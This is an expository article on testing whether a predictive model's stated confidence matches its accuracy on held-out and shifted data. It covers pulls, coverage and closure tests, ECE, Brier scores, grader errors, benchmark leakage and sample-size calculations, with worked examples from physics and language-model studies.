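# Testing a model's stated confidence on held-out and shifted data with pulls, coverage and closure tests

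## What a stated confidence claims and how physicists test such claims

A calibration test compares a predictive model's stated confidence in its answers with how often those answers are right. Language models, image classifiers and the neural networks that scientists fit to experimental data all report confidence as a probability for an answer, an error bar on a number, or a range of values meant to contain the true one. Meteorologists developed much of the method for judging such forecasts, and particle physicists have their own checks on error bars.

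Suppose a language model answers 400 questions and states 90% confidence in each answer. The questions are held-out data, which come from the same source as the model's training data but were not used in training. If the stated confidence is accurate, about 360 answers should be right. The model gets 352 right, or 88%. It then answers 400 questions from a different source, again with 90% confidence in each answer, and gets 312 right, or 78%.

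The held-out count falls short of 360 by 8, and the count from the second source falls short by 48. If every answer had exactly a 90% chance of being right and the answers were independent, the count would vary between batches of 400 with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 6. A shortfall of 8 or more would occur in roughly one batch in ten, so the held-out result gives no good reason to reject the claim. It does not prove the claim either, since any true rate from about 85% to 91% would fit 352 out of 400. A shortfall of 48 or more would occur less than once in a hundred billion batches, so the claim of 90% is false on the second source of questions. The model is overconfident there, meaning its stated confidence is well above its accuracy.

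### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of the answers given at 80%, 80% are right, and the same holds at every other level the model uses. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the formal condition. Applied to right and wrong answers, it reads

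E[ y | c(x) = v ] = v for every confidence v that occurs,

where c(x) is the confidence attached to the answer for input x, and y is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The practical value of the condition is that people can act on the number as it stands. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1 and getting caught without one costs 0.9, so the best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. With a calibrated forecast that rule remains the best one available, even if a better forecaster could have said more.

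Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. The first attaches 70% to every answer. The second attaches 90% to 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 50% to the other 500, of which 250 are right. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide which answers to check by hand, because it gives lower confidence to the 500 that are more likely to be wrong. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves more generally that a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the overall frequencies satisfies the calibration condition, just as the true probabilities for each input do.

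The missing property is sharpness, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) define in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* as the concentration of the forecasts. Unlike calibration, it doesn't depend on the outcomes. They simulate numerical forecasts on 10,000 occasions. On each, the current state of the weather sets the centre of the outcome, which varies around that centre with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal forecaster knows the state and quotes an error bar of 1. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the state, quotes the long-run average every time, and needs an error bar of √2, or about 1.41. Both forecasters' 68% intervals contain the outcome 68% of the time, but the climatological forecaster's are 41% wider. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

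### The reliability diagram, ECE and the Brier score

To draw a reliability diagram, a tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence there. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The 400 held-out answers give a single point at a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.88, slightly below the diagonal. The shifted answers give a point at the same confidence and an accuracy of 0.78, far below it.

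Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × | accₘ − confₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The measure is popular and easy to read, but it depends on where the tester draws the bins. The unbinned version can be even less reliable. Suppose the model that always gives 70% confidence instead gives 70.001% when it is right and 69.999% when it is wrong. No user would notice the change, yet the unbinned ECE rises from 0 to 0.42, because accuracy is now 100% at the higher value and 0% at the lower.

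The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. ECE lacks this property, and so the model that always states its average accuracy can get a perfect ECE. (For questions with several possible answers, some authors sum the squared differences over all of them and others take the average, so scores are comparable only under the same convention.)

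*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard breakdown of the Brier score as uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. For right-or-wrong answers, uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The model that always says 70% scores 0.21 − 0 + 0 = 0.21. The sharper model scores 0.21 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.17, which is better because it distinguishes easy questions from hard ones.

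| 400 answers at 90% | Held-out data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 352 | 312 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 78% |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.106 | 0.186 |

The Brier score in the last row is 0.080 worse on the shifted data, with 0.066 of that coming from the fall in accuracy and 0.014 from miscalibration. A worse Brier score on new data is therefore weak evidence about calibration until someone separates these two contributions.

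### Pulls, coverage tests and closure tests

A pull is the predicted value minus the observed value, divided by the stated uncertainty. A set of pulls shows whether the errors are as large as the error bars imply and whether they lean to one side. *GammaLib and ctools* (2016) describes a typical use in gamma-ray astronomy, where a script repeatedly simulates an observation with known properties, fits it and computes the pull for each fitted quantity. If the fit and its error bars are correct, the pulls follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Pulls are also widely used in particle physics, and Demortier and Lyons's guide to them, *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Pulls* (2008), began as an internal note for the CDF experiment at Fermilab. Particle physicists need such checks because error bars determine how much weight a measurement gets when it is combined with others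 and whether an excess of events counts as a discovery. If a physicist mistakenly halves an error bar, a deviation of 2.5 standard deviations, which chance produces about once in 80 trials, looks like the 5 that physicists customarily require for a discovery.

A coverage test checks whether stated intervals contain the truth as often as their label says. The tester compares nominal coverage (say 95%) with empirical coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. In particle physics, a quantity such as a particle's mass has a fixed but unknown true value. Cowan and Lista (2025), in *Statistics*, a chapter of the Particle Data Group's reference review, explain that the 95% therefore describes the procedure over many repetitions of the experiment and cannot be read as a probability for one finished interval. Physicists can rarely repeat the experiment, but they can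 simulate it many times at a chosen true value and count how often the interval contains that value. Such simulations show, for example, that if an analyst looks at the data before deciding whether to report an upper limit or a two-sided interval, coverage falls below the nominal level for some true values, even though each method is sound by itself. Predictions about new cases are easier to test because the outcome eventually becomes available, so a tester can check whether it fell inside the interval (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*).

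A closure test checks the whole analysis. The tester chooses a truth, generates artificial data from it, runs the full procedure as though the truth were unknown, and sees whether the result agrees with the truth within its stated uncertainty. This is the main way to test stated uncertainties when the true answer is never known. That is the case for parton distribution functions, which describe how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, because physicists infer them from many noisy and sometimes conflicting experiments. Barontini, Costantini and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the faithfulness of PDF uncertainties in the presence of inconsistent data*, fit them with neural networks to many sets of artificial data, each a different "run of the universe" with the same underlying truth. *Global analyses of helicity-dependent parton distribution functions* (2026) gives the criterion for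 success, which is that the truth should lie within the 68% interval in 68% of the repeated tests.

### Coverage on average and coverage for a given kind of input

All these tests average over cases, so errors in opposite directions can offset each other. Suppose the 400 held-out questions consist of 260 factual questions, of which the model gets 247 right (95%), and 140 arithmetic problems, of which it gets 105 right (75%). The stated 90% is too low for the factual questions and much too high for the arithmetic problems, but neither error is visible in the total, which is still 352.

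Statisticians distinguish the marginal coverage of intervals, which is averaged over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which must hold for each kind of input. Gneiting and colleagues examine a forecaster whose forecasts are centred half a standard deviation too high on a random third of occasions and half a standard deviation too low on another third. On the rest, they are centred correctly but have error bars 30% too wide. The 68% intervals contain the outcome about 62%, 62% and 81% of the time respectively. The average is 68.5%, so the forecaster would pass a marginal coverage test even though every forecast has the wrong centre or width.

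Most users probably want conditional coverage, but it is much harder to get. Conformal prediction, which sets the size of intervals from past errors, guarantees only marginal coverage. Haußmann and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage at every input without assumptions about the data. Testers can still check groups that they name in advance. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease-risk model that is calibrated for the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure. They discuss multicalibration, a stronger requirement that a model be calibrated within each of a large collection of subgroups. Someone still has to choose the subgroups, and the data limit how many the tester can check.

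### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data on which people use it. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes three basic kinds. Here x denotes the input, t the true answer, P the old data and Q the new data.

In a **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs changes (Q(x) ≠ P(x)), but the relation between input and answer stays the same (Q(t | x) = P(t | x)). This alone could produce the drop in the 400-answer example. If the new batch has 60 factual questions and 340 arithmetic problems, and the model does as well on each type as before, it gets 57 + 255 = 312 right.

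In **label shift**, or prior probability shift, the frequency of each answer changes, so Q(t) ≠ P(t), while Q(x | t) = P(x | t). Suppose half the patients at one clinic have a disease, and a model correctly gives a 90% probability of disease when a scan shows a particular pattern. That pattern must be nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy. At a clinic where only 10% of patients have the disease, the same pattern implies a probability of just 50%, even though the disease looks the same on scans.

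In **concept shift**, the inputs keep the same distribution but the right answers for given inputs change (Q(x) = P(x), while Q(t | x) ≠ P(t | x)). Whether a news story is "local" depends on where the newspaper is, so a classifier that sorts stories correctly for one city will mislabel some of them for another.

Real data may not fit any one of these kinds of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) reports criticism that covariate shift and label shift are each too narrow on their own for common tasks, and studies a broader type that combines the two. We also can't tell from a count such as 312 out of 400 which kind of shift caused it.

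Gopalan and Hu define calibration relative to a particular data distribution, so passing a calibration test on one distribution does not show that a model is calibrated on another. If the stated confidence is correct for every individual input, the model stays calibrated when the mix of inputs changes. But a test on held-out data cannot establish this, because it checks only averages. Medical risk models have the same problem. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, risk estimates from a model developed in a specialist hospital may be invalid for patients at a regional one.

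In a small experiment, Haußmann and colleagues fitted a curve to data from a limited range using four methods. All four had close to nominal coverage inside that range. When the test also included points outside it, coverage clearly departed from nominal for all four methods and their pulls spread out.

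## Choosing the confidence to test and the data to test it on

Before computing any statistic, a tester has to decide which form of confidence to test, how to grade the answers, which questions to use and how many. A poor choice can make a calibrated model look overconfident or hide real overconfidence.

### Six forms of stated confidence

| Stated confidence | Event it is a probability of | Access needed |
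|---|---|---|
| Image classifier's class probability | The image belongs to the predicted class | The model's output probabilities |
| Language model's token probability | This token comes next in the text | Token probabilities, which not every provider supplies |
| Percentage written out by a language model | The answer is right, if the prompt asks for that | Text output |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Another sample gives the same answer | Text output, many times per question |
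| Requested interval | The true value lies in the range | Text output |
| Predicted mean with an error bar | None, until someone assumes a shape for the errors | A model that outputs both numbers |

An image classifier spreads its probability over a fixed list of classes, so a picture of something not on the list still gets a class and a confidence. Training can also leave a classifier severely overconfident even when it makes few errors. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that developers watch the error rate and often keep training after the loss on test data (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) has started to rise.

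Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a multiple-choice test, a single token such as "B" is the whole answer, and its probability is a natural measure of confidence. The probability of a longer answer also depends on its length. If each token has a probability of 0.97, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.91 and a ten-token answer 0.74, even if both say the same thing. Averaging per token removes most of this effect, but the result is no longer the probability of any answer. With a reasoning model, the average mostly reflects the long working before the answer. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) therefore also test a version that uses only the tokens of the final answer. But those probabilities are conditional on the working, so they can be close to 1 even when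 the working contains a mistake.

A written percentage is the easiest confidence to get, but models use very little of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 on three benchmarks. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right on 85% of those questions. A reliability diagram for such a model has only two or three well-measured points. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better in every model tested.

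The wording and timing of the request also change the stated confidence, so a test result applies to a particular model and prompt together. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three prompt formats, including a number from 0 to 100 and a choice of five verbal labels, and concludes that written confidence is not a stable property of a model. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.341 on logic problems when it gave its confidence before solving them and 0.472 when it gave it afterwards. In many other cases, confidence given afterwards was better calibrated.

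Agreement among samples can be measured without access to the model's probabilities, but as Zollo and colleagues note, it is not a probability of being right. A model that makes the same mistake every time has 100% agreement. Zollo and colleagues use agreement because it tracked accuracy fairly well across 36 combinations of models and datasets. It is also noisy when measured from few samples. If the true rate of agreement is 90%, the observed rate has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 10 samples and 4 points with 50.

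A model asked for intervals can reach any coverage by making them wide enough, so the tester needs to check their width too. Asking for 50% and 90% intervals on the same questions shows whether the model gives wider intervals for higher confidence. If the model gives a mean and error bar instead, the tester has to find out whether the error bar covers only the uncertainty in the mean or also the scatter of individual outcomes. Suppose outcomes scatter around the true mean with a standard deviation of 3, and the model's estimate of that mean has an uncertainty of 1. The right error bar for a single new outcome is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2. A tester who used 1 would find errors about three times larger than expected and wrongly conclude that the model was overconfident.

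### Confidence in a meaning

A language model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The model divides its probability among these strings, but a user cares only about the total probability of the answers that mean Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether that total is calibrated, even though training scores only the next token.

They gave each model five worked examples and then a question, and drew 50 responses at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. For maths problems, a program extracted the final answer. For other responses, a second language model extracted a short answer, and on trivia and factual questions it also grouped answers with the same meaning. The "semantic confidence" is the share of responses in the largest group, and the answer counts as right if that group matches the reference. They ran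 more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems, one of trivia and one of hard factual questions.

Base models, trained only to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference. Instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests, were often overconfident. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a set of mostly competition-level maths problems, the calibration error (a smoothed form of ECE) was about 0.03 or less for the base model's short answers and as high as 0.95 for the instruction-tuned version.

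Nakkiran and colleagues propose that training produces calibration because a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its loss. If a model has 70% semantic confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, lowering the probability of every string in its most likely group of answers would reduce the loss, and ordinary training should already have found such an easy improvement. But the model can make this change only if it can predict, before writing the first token, how its answers will be distributed. The researchers prove that calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left, though their argument that training reaches that point is partly heuristic. They tested the explanation by training small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone, and calibration was worse where this prediction was harder.

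The argument does not cover training on other objectives. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences between pairs of responses. The argument also does not cover chain-of-thought prompts, where the model works through a problem before answering and usually can't predict its answer at the start. On maths problems, base models using chain of thought were underconfident.

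That underconfidence depends on the choice of event. Suppose that for every question, 60% of the samples give the right answer and the rest give various wrong ones. The semantic confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is always right, so the model looks underconfident by 40 points. But a single sample is right 60% of the time, so 60% is the correct confidence for someone who takes only one.

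### Confidence in a model's own answers

Most people use instruction-tuned models through a chat template, a format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of the template from that of the tuning. It tests six open-weight models (two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families) on MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and uses the token probability of each option as the model's confidence in that option.

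Averaged over the six, ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the instruction-tuned models without the template and 0.220 with it. Accuracy rose from 68% to 72% and then 73%. Tuning therefore caused most of the increase in calibration error and raised accuracy modestly.

In a second experiment, the model saw a question with an answer already filled in and gave its confidence in that answer. The same answer appeared either as the assistant's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The experiment measured confidence as a percentage, as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability of "true" when the model judged the answer. Average confidence was higher for the assistant's answer by 18, 27 and 16 percentage points respectively. For GPT-5.2, it was higher by 11, 22 and 8 points.

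The experiment presented each of the four options in turn as the assistant's own answer, so three quarters of these answers were wrong by design. The ECE values in the second experiment are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, where a model gives its confidence only in the answer it prefers. This does not affect the comparison between the two framings. Confidence was also higher for the assistant's answers than for the user's on grade-school maths questions, which had no options, by 10 to 20 points. The confidences in the four options of an MMLU question should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged 198% to 315% when the answers came from the assistant and 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

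Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence, which reduced miscalibration without retraining. But the test prompt has to match the one people will use, because a model that passes with its answers moved into the user's message may still be overconfident in an ordinary chat.

### Grading the answers

Someone or something has to decide which answers are correct. For free-form answers this is now often another language model. Suppose the grader accepts a share q₁ of right answers and rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is θ, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected measured accuracy as

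p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Take a grader with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.80, and a model that is perfectly calibrated:

| Stated confidence and true accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as graded | 57.5% | 65% | 72.5% | 80% | 87.5% |

The grader's errors alone make the model appear underconfident below 80% and overconfident above it. The same errors can also hide real overconfidence. If a model's stated confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy falls from 90% on held-out data to 60% on shifted data, its graded accuracy falls only from 87.5% to 65%. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language-model graders tend to accept wrong answers, which hides overconfidence most where accuracy is low.

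Lee and colleagues correct the result by solving the formula for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With p = 0.875 this gives 0.675 / 0.75 = 0.90, as it should. To estimate q₀ and q₁, people have to grade a sample of the same answers. In one of the paper's examples, if the main test set is very large, about 200 human-graded answers are enough for a confidence interval on accuracy narrower than 10 points. The correction still works when accuracy changes between datasets, provided the grader's two error rates stay the same. They may change if, say, the grader is weaker in a new language.

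It also assumes that the grader errs equally often at every level of confidence. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show how this assumption can fail. Some graders count words shared with a reference answer, which favours short answers, and the probability of a whole response is also higher for short ones. Under such graders, a "confidence" based only on answer length performed competitively, but it came last under language-model graders. Language-model graders also agreed best with people on 450 answers, each checked by four annotators. The authors still warn against using one model both to grade and to supply the confidence, because its errors in the two roles may be related.

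Some answers are hard for any grader. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up a set of short factual questions and found their automatic grader inconsistent on near-misses, such as 180 for a reference answer of 200, and on replies that hedge or decline to answer. Replacing exact numbers with acceptable ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The tester should set such ranges and decide how to count refusals before seeing the results.

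Answer keys contain errors too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) identifies wrong labels on about 6% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard image collection. If 6% of keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key, a true accuracy of 90% is measured as 84.6%. Hard benchmarks can have far more errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, confirmed 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On questions whose wording or key had been wrong, models scored 30 to 40 points higher after the repairs. If their confidence stayed the same, their apparent overconfidence on those questions fell by the same amount.

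### Separate data for separate jobs

A full test needs up to four kinds of data set. The tester uses a tuning set to choose the prompt, the confidence scale and other settings, and a calibration set to fit any correction to the stated confidence. The tester then checks the result on a held-out test set of similar data and on one or more shifted sets.

The data used to correct a model's confidence should not also be used to test it. In the example of 400 held-out answers, a tester could replace every 90% with the observed 88%. The ECE on those answers would drop from 0.02 to zero, whether or not 88% is right for new questions. Zollo and colleagues take 1,000 questions per dataset, use 40% for calibration and 60% for testing, and average over ten random splits. When their method has to learn a confidence score before correcting it, they split the calibration data in half so that each step has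 its own data. Near-duplicate questions should stay on the same side of a split. The original SimpleQA, for example, had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

The labels in the calibration set need the same care as the test labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports an experiment with deliberately wrong labels in both the training and calibration data. With clean labels, a classifier's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 10% of labels wrong at random, it was 4.6 points below, and with 40% wrong, 24.3 points below. ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so it only fell from 7.0% with clean labels to 6.4% with 10% wrong. The experiment can't separate the effect of bad training labels from that of bad calibration labels.

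Shifted sets are most informative when the shift comes in steps, because the tester can then see where calibration starts to fail:

- **Image corruptions** allow the most control. The tester applies blur or noise at several strengths to the same test images, so only the image quality changes. People should still be able to recognise the object at the highest strength, or the label no longer means much.
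- **New languages** work in a similar way if the questions are translations of each other. Zollo and colleagues use maths problems in eight languages. A faulty translation has the same effect as a wrong answer key.
- **New subjects** have no natural order of severity, so the tester has to fix one in advance, for example by how much the vocabulary overlaps with that of the calibration questions.
- **Later dates** are the closest to what happens in use, but they mix new topics with changed answers to old questions. The starting point is also uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) finds that several language models have more than one partial knowledge cutoff, possibly from different stages of training, so a developer's stated date may not be a clean boundary.

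### Leakage from training data

Held-out questions are useful only if the model has not already seen the answers. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of overlap between training and test data: exact copies of test questions, questions with the same meaning, and other questions from the same source. Held-out questions are meant to come from the same source as the training data, so the third kind is a mistake only when a tester presents the questions as unlike the data the model was trained on.

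For any test, removing exact duplicates of the questions from the training data is not enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that rewordings, fragments of solutions and online discussions can remain and still point to the answer. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, some base models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers from 20 benchmarks. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models to be the best calibrated, so leakage is worth ruling out in them too.

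Leakage can make an overconfident model look calibrated. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answers and gets 352 of 400 held-out questions right, or 88%, a gap of 2 points. If 100 of those questions were in the training data and the model got all of them right, it got only 252 of the other 300 right, or 84%. The gap on unseen questions is then 6 points. Leakage also distorts the comparison with shifted data, since part of the fall in accuracy would come from losing the leaked answers.

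### How many answers are enough

Suppose a model states 90% for every answer and the tester wants to detect a gap of size d between that figure and its accuracy. If the claim is true and the answers are independent, the observed accuracy over n answers has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n), with p = 0.9

For a gap of d to equal three standard errors, d = 3 × SE. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

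n = 9 × p(1 − p) / d²

At 90% the numerator is 9 × 0.09 = 0.81. A 5-point gap needs 0.81 / 0.05² = 324 answers, and a 2-point gap needs 0.81 / 0.02² = 2,025. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap, and it is larger for confidence levels closer to 50%:

| Stated confidence | Answers for a 5-point gap | Answers for a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 5,625 |
| 70% | 756 | 4,725 |
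| 90% | 324 | 2,025 |

The 400 held-out answers were therefore too few to settle whether their 2-point gap was real.

These are minimum figures. With 324 answers and a true accuracy of 85%, the observed gap will be below three standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching three standard errors, the tester needs about 580 answers for a 5-point gap and 3,440 for a 2-point gap. The figures apply separately to each confidence level or group the tester wants to judge, so eight languages need at least 8 × 324 = 2,592 answers. Detecting a 5-point difference between held-out and shifted accuracy takes about 650 answers in each set, because both measurements have errors. All these numbers go up if the questions are related to each other.

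Sample size also affects which form of confidence is practical. A written percentage for 2,025 questions takes 2,025 responses, while measuring agreement among 50 samples per question takes 101,250. Collecting more answers doesn't correct grading errors. The grader in the earlier example makes a calibrated model look 2.5 points overconfident at 90%. With 324 answers, that gap is 1.5 standard errors and would probably pass as chance. With 2,025, it is 3.75 standard errors, and the tester would wrongly reject the claim that the model is calibrated.

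## Pull tests for answers that are right or wrong

A gap measured in standard errors is a pull. The sample-size calculation assumed that every answer had the same stated confidence, but a pull can also combine answers with different ones. Let pᵢ be the stated confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the confidence is accurate, yᵢ has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Means add, and so do variances when the answers are independent. The number of right answers therefore has an expected value of Σpᵢ and a standard deviation of √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which gives

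pull = (Σpᵢ − Σyᵢ) / √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For 400 answers at 90% confidence, the expected number of correct answers is 360 and the standard deviation is 6. The pull is (360 − 352) / 6 = 1.3 on the held-out data and (360 − 312) / 6 = 8 on the shifted data. Both are positive because the model got fewer answers right than its stated confidence implies.

When confidences differ, the tester has to add up the variances of the individual answers. The sharper model described earlier gives 90% confidence to 500 answers and 50% to the other 500, so its expected number right is 700, with a standard deviation of √(45 + 125) = 13.0. A tester who gave all 1,000 answers the average confidence of 70% would get a standard deviation of 14.5 instead, making every pull about 10% too small.

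Each probability a classifier outputs implies a standard deviation, so we can compute a pull for a batch of answers. Haußmann and colleagues leave pull plots out of their classification example because classifiers don't output standard deviations explicitly.

### One answer and many

For a single answer with 90% stated confidence, the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The pull can take only two values, (0.9 − 1) / 0.3 = −0.33 for a right answer and 0.9 / 0.3 = +3 for a wrong one. If the 90% is accurate, the mean is 0.9 × (−0.33) + 0.1 × 3 = 0 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 9 = 1, the same as for a standard Gaussian. But the distribution has a very different shape, since this pull equals 3 once in ten answers, while a standard Gaussian exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws.

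A histogram of single-answer pulls and its width are therefore of little use. At 50% confidence every pull is +1 or −1, so the average squared pull is 1 whether the model gets all the answers right or none. At 90% the squared pulls depend on whether the answers are right, but they add no information. Koziol (2020), in *A Note on Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models with Copas Statistics*, gives the mean and variance of the sum of the squared pulls. For the 400-answer example, the sum is 1.3 standard deviations above its mean on the held-out data and 8 on the shifted data, the same as the pulls already found.

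Sums of many answers approach a Gaussian. With 10 answers at 90%, the pull can't fall below −1.05, the value it has when all ten are right, which happens 35% of the time. With 400 answers it can go as low as −6.7, so the limit hardly matters. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five expected right answers and five expected wrong ones in the batch, which requires 50 answers at 90% and 500 at 99%. For smaller batches the tester can use an exact binomial test.

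A stated confidence of 100% has zero variance, so one wrong answer disproves it, and the pull is undefined if every answer in the batch has 100% confidence. Models often give 100% when they write their confidence as a percentage. In the test described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 68% of questions. One solution is to treat a whole-number 100 as 99.5%, the lowest value that rounds to it, as long as the tester decides this before grading.

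The formula also assumes that answers are independent. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, relax this assumption by describing a result in which the pull still approaches a Gaussian if each probability accounts for earlier outcomes, as a daily weather forecast can. But a language model answering a batch of questions usually gets no feedback between them. If one wrong fact spoils 20 answers, the count varies more than the formula implies, and the pull is likely to be too far from zero.

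### Errors that cancel

The overall pull depends only on totals, so errors in different parts of the reliability diagram can cancel. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes measures such as the difference between average confidence and average accuracy as crude for the same reason. Apart from its sign, that difference equals ECE with a single bin.

Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to 200 answers and 90% to another 200. It gets 140 of the first group right (70%) and 160 of the second (80%). The expected total is 120 + 180 = 300 and the actual total is 140 + 160 = 300, so the overall pull is exactly 0. Separate pulls for the two levels show the problem:

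- At 60%, the pull is (120 − 140) / √48 = −2.9, so the model is underconfident.
- At 90%, the pull is (180 − 160) / √18 = +4.7, so the model is overconfident.

The tester squares each bin's pull before adding them up, so that positive and negative pulls don't cancel. If the stated confidence is accurate and each bin is large enough, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per bin. Here the sum is 8.3 + 22.2 = 30.6, and accurate confidence would produce a value above 6.0 only 5% of the time. There are fewer degrees of freedom if the tester has already used the same answers to fit or correct the confidence.

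Squaring the pulls removes the direction of each error, so a report should also give the separate pulls. But one large pull among many is weak evidence that the model's confidence is inaccurate. With ten bins and accurate confidence, there is a 37% chance that at least one pull will be beyond ±2.

The chi-squared test can also miss an error that the overall pull detects. Suppose ten bins of equal variance each have a pull of +1. Their squares add up to 10, which is the average for ten degrees of freedom. But the overall pull is √10 ≈ 3.2, which is large enough that ten small errors in the same direction are unlikely to be chance.

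Binning by confidence can't reveal when overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others with the same stated confidence. For example, all 400 held-out answers were at 90%, and their overall pull was only 1.3. Split by subject, the pulls are −2.7 for the 260 factual questions (247 right) and +5.9 for the 140 arithmetic problems (105 right). The same formula works for any groups, provided the tester chooses them without looking at which answers were wrong.

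### A test on open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, provide results that suit this test. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unresolved conjectures in geometric analysis and state its probability of settling each one, which had to be at least 50%. They then set aside 13 that had already been solved or whose statements were faulty. The model attempted the other 87 and solved 9, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Lean. Its stated probabilities added up to 53.7. The pulls below follow from the published results:

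| Stated probability | Conjectures | Expected solved | Solved | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 22.1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 11.8 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 12.3 | 3 | 5.1 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 6.6 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.0 |
| All | 87 | 53.7 | 9 | 10.1 |

The pulls in all five bands have the same sign, so they don't cancel, and the overall pull is larger than the pull in any one band. The pull of 3.0 in the 90% band comes from a single failure, which would happen one time in ten even if the stated 90% confidence were accurate. Merging the top three bands gives each band at least five expected failures, and chi-squared is then about 106 with three degrees of freedom.

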